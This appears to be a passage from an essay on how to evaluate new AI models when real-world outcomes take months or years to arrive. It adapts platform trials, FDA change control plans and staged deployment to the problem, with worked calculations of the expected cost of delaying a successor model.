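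That study had no human users, so it can't show whether the Oxford result still holds. A bridge for the Oxford trial would need new participants, randomly assigned to GPT-4o or a current model, because people may also have become better at using chatbots since 2024. It would have to run while GPT-4o is still available.

A bridge costs little if a program can grade the answers, and more if experts have to. Like a backtest, a bridge can't show the outcome of a choice that only the new model makes, so evaluators still have to wait for it.

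### Trials that add new models

Medical researchers sometimes run a single trial, called a platform trial, for many years and add new treatments as they appear. STAMPEDE, a mainly British prostate cancer trial, started in 2005 and added the drug abiraterone in 2011. The researchers compared patients on abiraterone with only those control patients who joined over the same period, and reported in 2017 that the drug reduced deaths.

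Comparing models only within the same period corrects for other changes. Suppose an old AI model succeeds on 50% of a laboratory's projects in the first year and 60% in the second, after the laboratory buys better equipment. A new model is introduced in the second year and succeeds on 65%. Its success rate is 15 points higher than the old model's in the first year, but only five points higher than the old model's in the second. If the laboratory had stopped using the old model after the first year, it would have credited the new model with the effect of the equipment.

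To run such a trial, the laboratory assigns each new project at random to one of the available models. It adds another arm when a new model comes out. When a provider retires a model, that arm takes no new projects, but the laboratory continues to follow those already under way. The old model therefore has to be available only while projects are starting, not for the years until they finish.

The main difficulty is the number of projects a trial needs. Each arm needs about 390 projects for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60%. A software company might reach that number in weeks, while a drug company might never reach it. Testing two new models against one shared arm that uses the old model needs a quarter fewer projects than running two separate trials. Some users will also refuse to work with an older model, just as METR's programmers refused to work without AI. The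 trial also can't make outcomes arrive sooner. The abiraterone result came more than five years after its arm opened.

### Predetermined change control plans

Medical device makers often want to improve software that regulators have already reviewed. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company may then make the planned changes without applying again, as long as it follows the agreed procedure. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, completed in December 2024, a plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their risks and benefits.

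Suppose a company sells software that finds lung tumours on X-rays and plans to retrain it on images from newer scanners. In a protocol written beforehand, the company specifies which images it will use to test the new version, what share of tumours that version must find and how many false alarms it may raise. If the new version fails the test, the company doesn't release it.

Such a plan lets each new version rely on the original review, but the company needs new test images for each update, since reusing the same ones would inflate the results. It should also compare every version with the one the FDA first reviewed. If the plan allows each update to be one percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points without violating the plan. Statisticians call this gradual decline biocreep. To prevent it, the company has to keep the original version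 working.

The approach suits changes that a company can describe in advance. It is harder to use for a device built on another company's general-purpose model, because the device maker doesn't know what the next release will change. The tests also cover only results available before an update. They can show that the software finds more tumours, but it takes years to learn whether patients live longer as a result.

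### Staged deployment

Developers can also limit the harm from an unproven model by giving it few cases at first and more as its record grows. Several already restrict early access to their most capable models. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) reports that Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity workers, and compares this kind of release to the phases of a drug trial. The comparison is only partly right, because drug investigators normally register their measures of success in advance, while the AI companies decide who gets access by criteria that outsiders can't check. Restricted access also means that few people can test the model independently, and specialists' results may not apply to the general public.

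A more formal method bases the size of the next stage on the record so far. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, mention a version for self-driving cars called "confidence bootstrapping", in which past safe operation supports a cautious prediction about a limited period ahead.

The simplest form of this uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which puts the chance of s more hours without a failure, after t hours without one, at t/(t + s). Here, cases replace hours. Suppose a company has 100 cases without a failure and wants to reach 10,000. If it accepts a 50% chance of a failure at each stage, it can double the total each time and needs seven stages. If it accepts only a 10% chance, each stage can add a ninth of the existing record, and it needs 44 stages.

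Each stage has to wait for the outcomes of the one before. Seven stages take a week if outcomes take a day, but 14 years if they take 24 months. A developer with good reason to believe that the new model is no worse than the old one can justify larger stages, but still has to wait as long for each stage's outcomes. When outcomes are slow, a developer who wants to expand a model's use within its lifetime has to rely on early signals and can use the outcomes only as a later check.

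### The cost of holding back a better model

A company can replace a model before its record is complete and still learn how its past work turned out, as long as someone keeps tracking the outcomes. Delaying the successor does provide more cases from the old model, and it protects users if the successor turns out to be worse.

Suppose the company handles 1,000 cases a month and outcomes take 24 months to arrive. The successor has an 80% chance of raising the success rate by five percentage points and a 20% chance of lowering it by ten. Holding it back for 24 months gives up an expected 0.8 × 50 × 24 = 960 successes and avoids an expected 0.2 × 100 × 24 = 480 failures, so the delay results in 480 fewer successes on average.

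In general, if p is the probability that the successor is better, g the gain if it is and h the loss if it is worse, holding it back is worthwhile when

(1 − p)h > pg

With p at 80%, the possible loss has to be more than four times the possible gain, or over 20 points in this example. The length of the delay scales the gain and the loss equally, so it doesn't change which choice is better. But the choice does depend on how serious the failures are. If a success saves an hour of work and a failure can injure a patient, the company should compare the amounts of harm and benefit, not the number of cases.

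The company can also divide the cases between the two models:

| Share of cases given to the successor | Expected extra successes over 24 months | Extra failures if the successor is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 48 | 240 |
| 50% | 240 | 1,200 |
| 90% | 432 | 2,160 |
| 100% | 480 | 2,400 |

Giving the old model 10% of cases for only six months would result in an expected 12 fewer successes. The old model would handle 600 cases and the successor 5,400 over the same period. Once the outcomes are known, the difference between the models would have a standard error of about two points, small enough to distinguish a successor that is five points better from one that is ten points worse. This is a small loss for a fair comparison, but it does little to protect users in the meantime, because 90% of cases already go to the successor. A company that is mainly worried about harm should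 start by giving the successor only 10% of cases and accept the lost benefit.

Waiting for complete records every time would sacrifice much more performance. With releases every six months, the company would always be four releases behind, a gap of 20 percentage points if each release improves the success rate by five.
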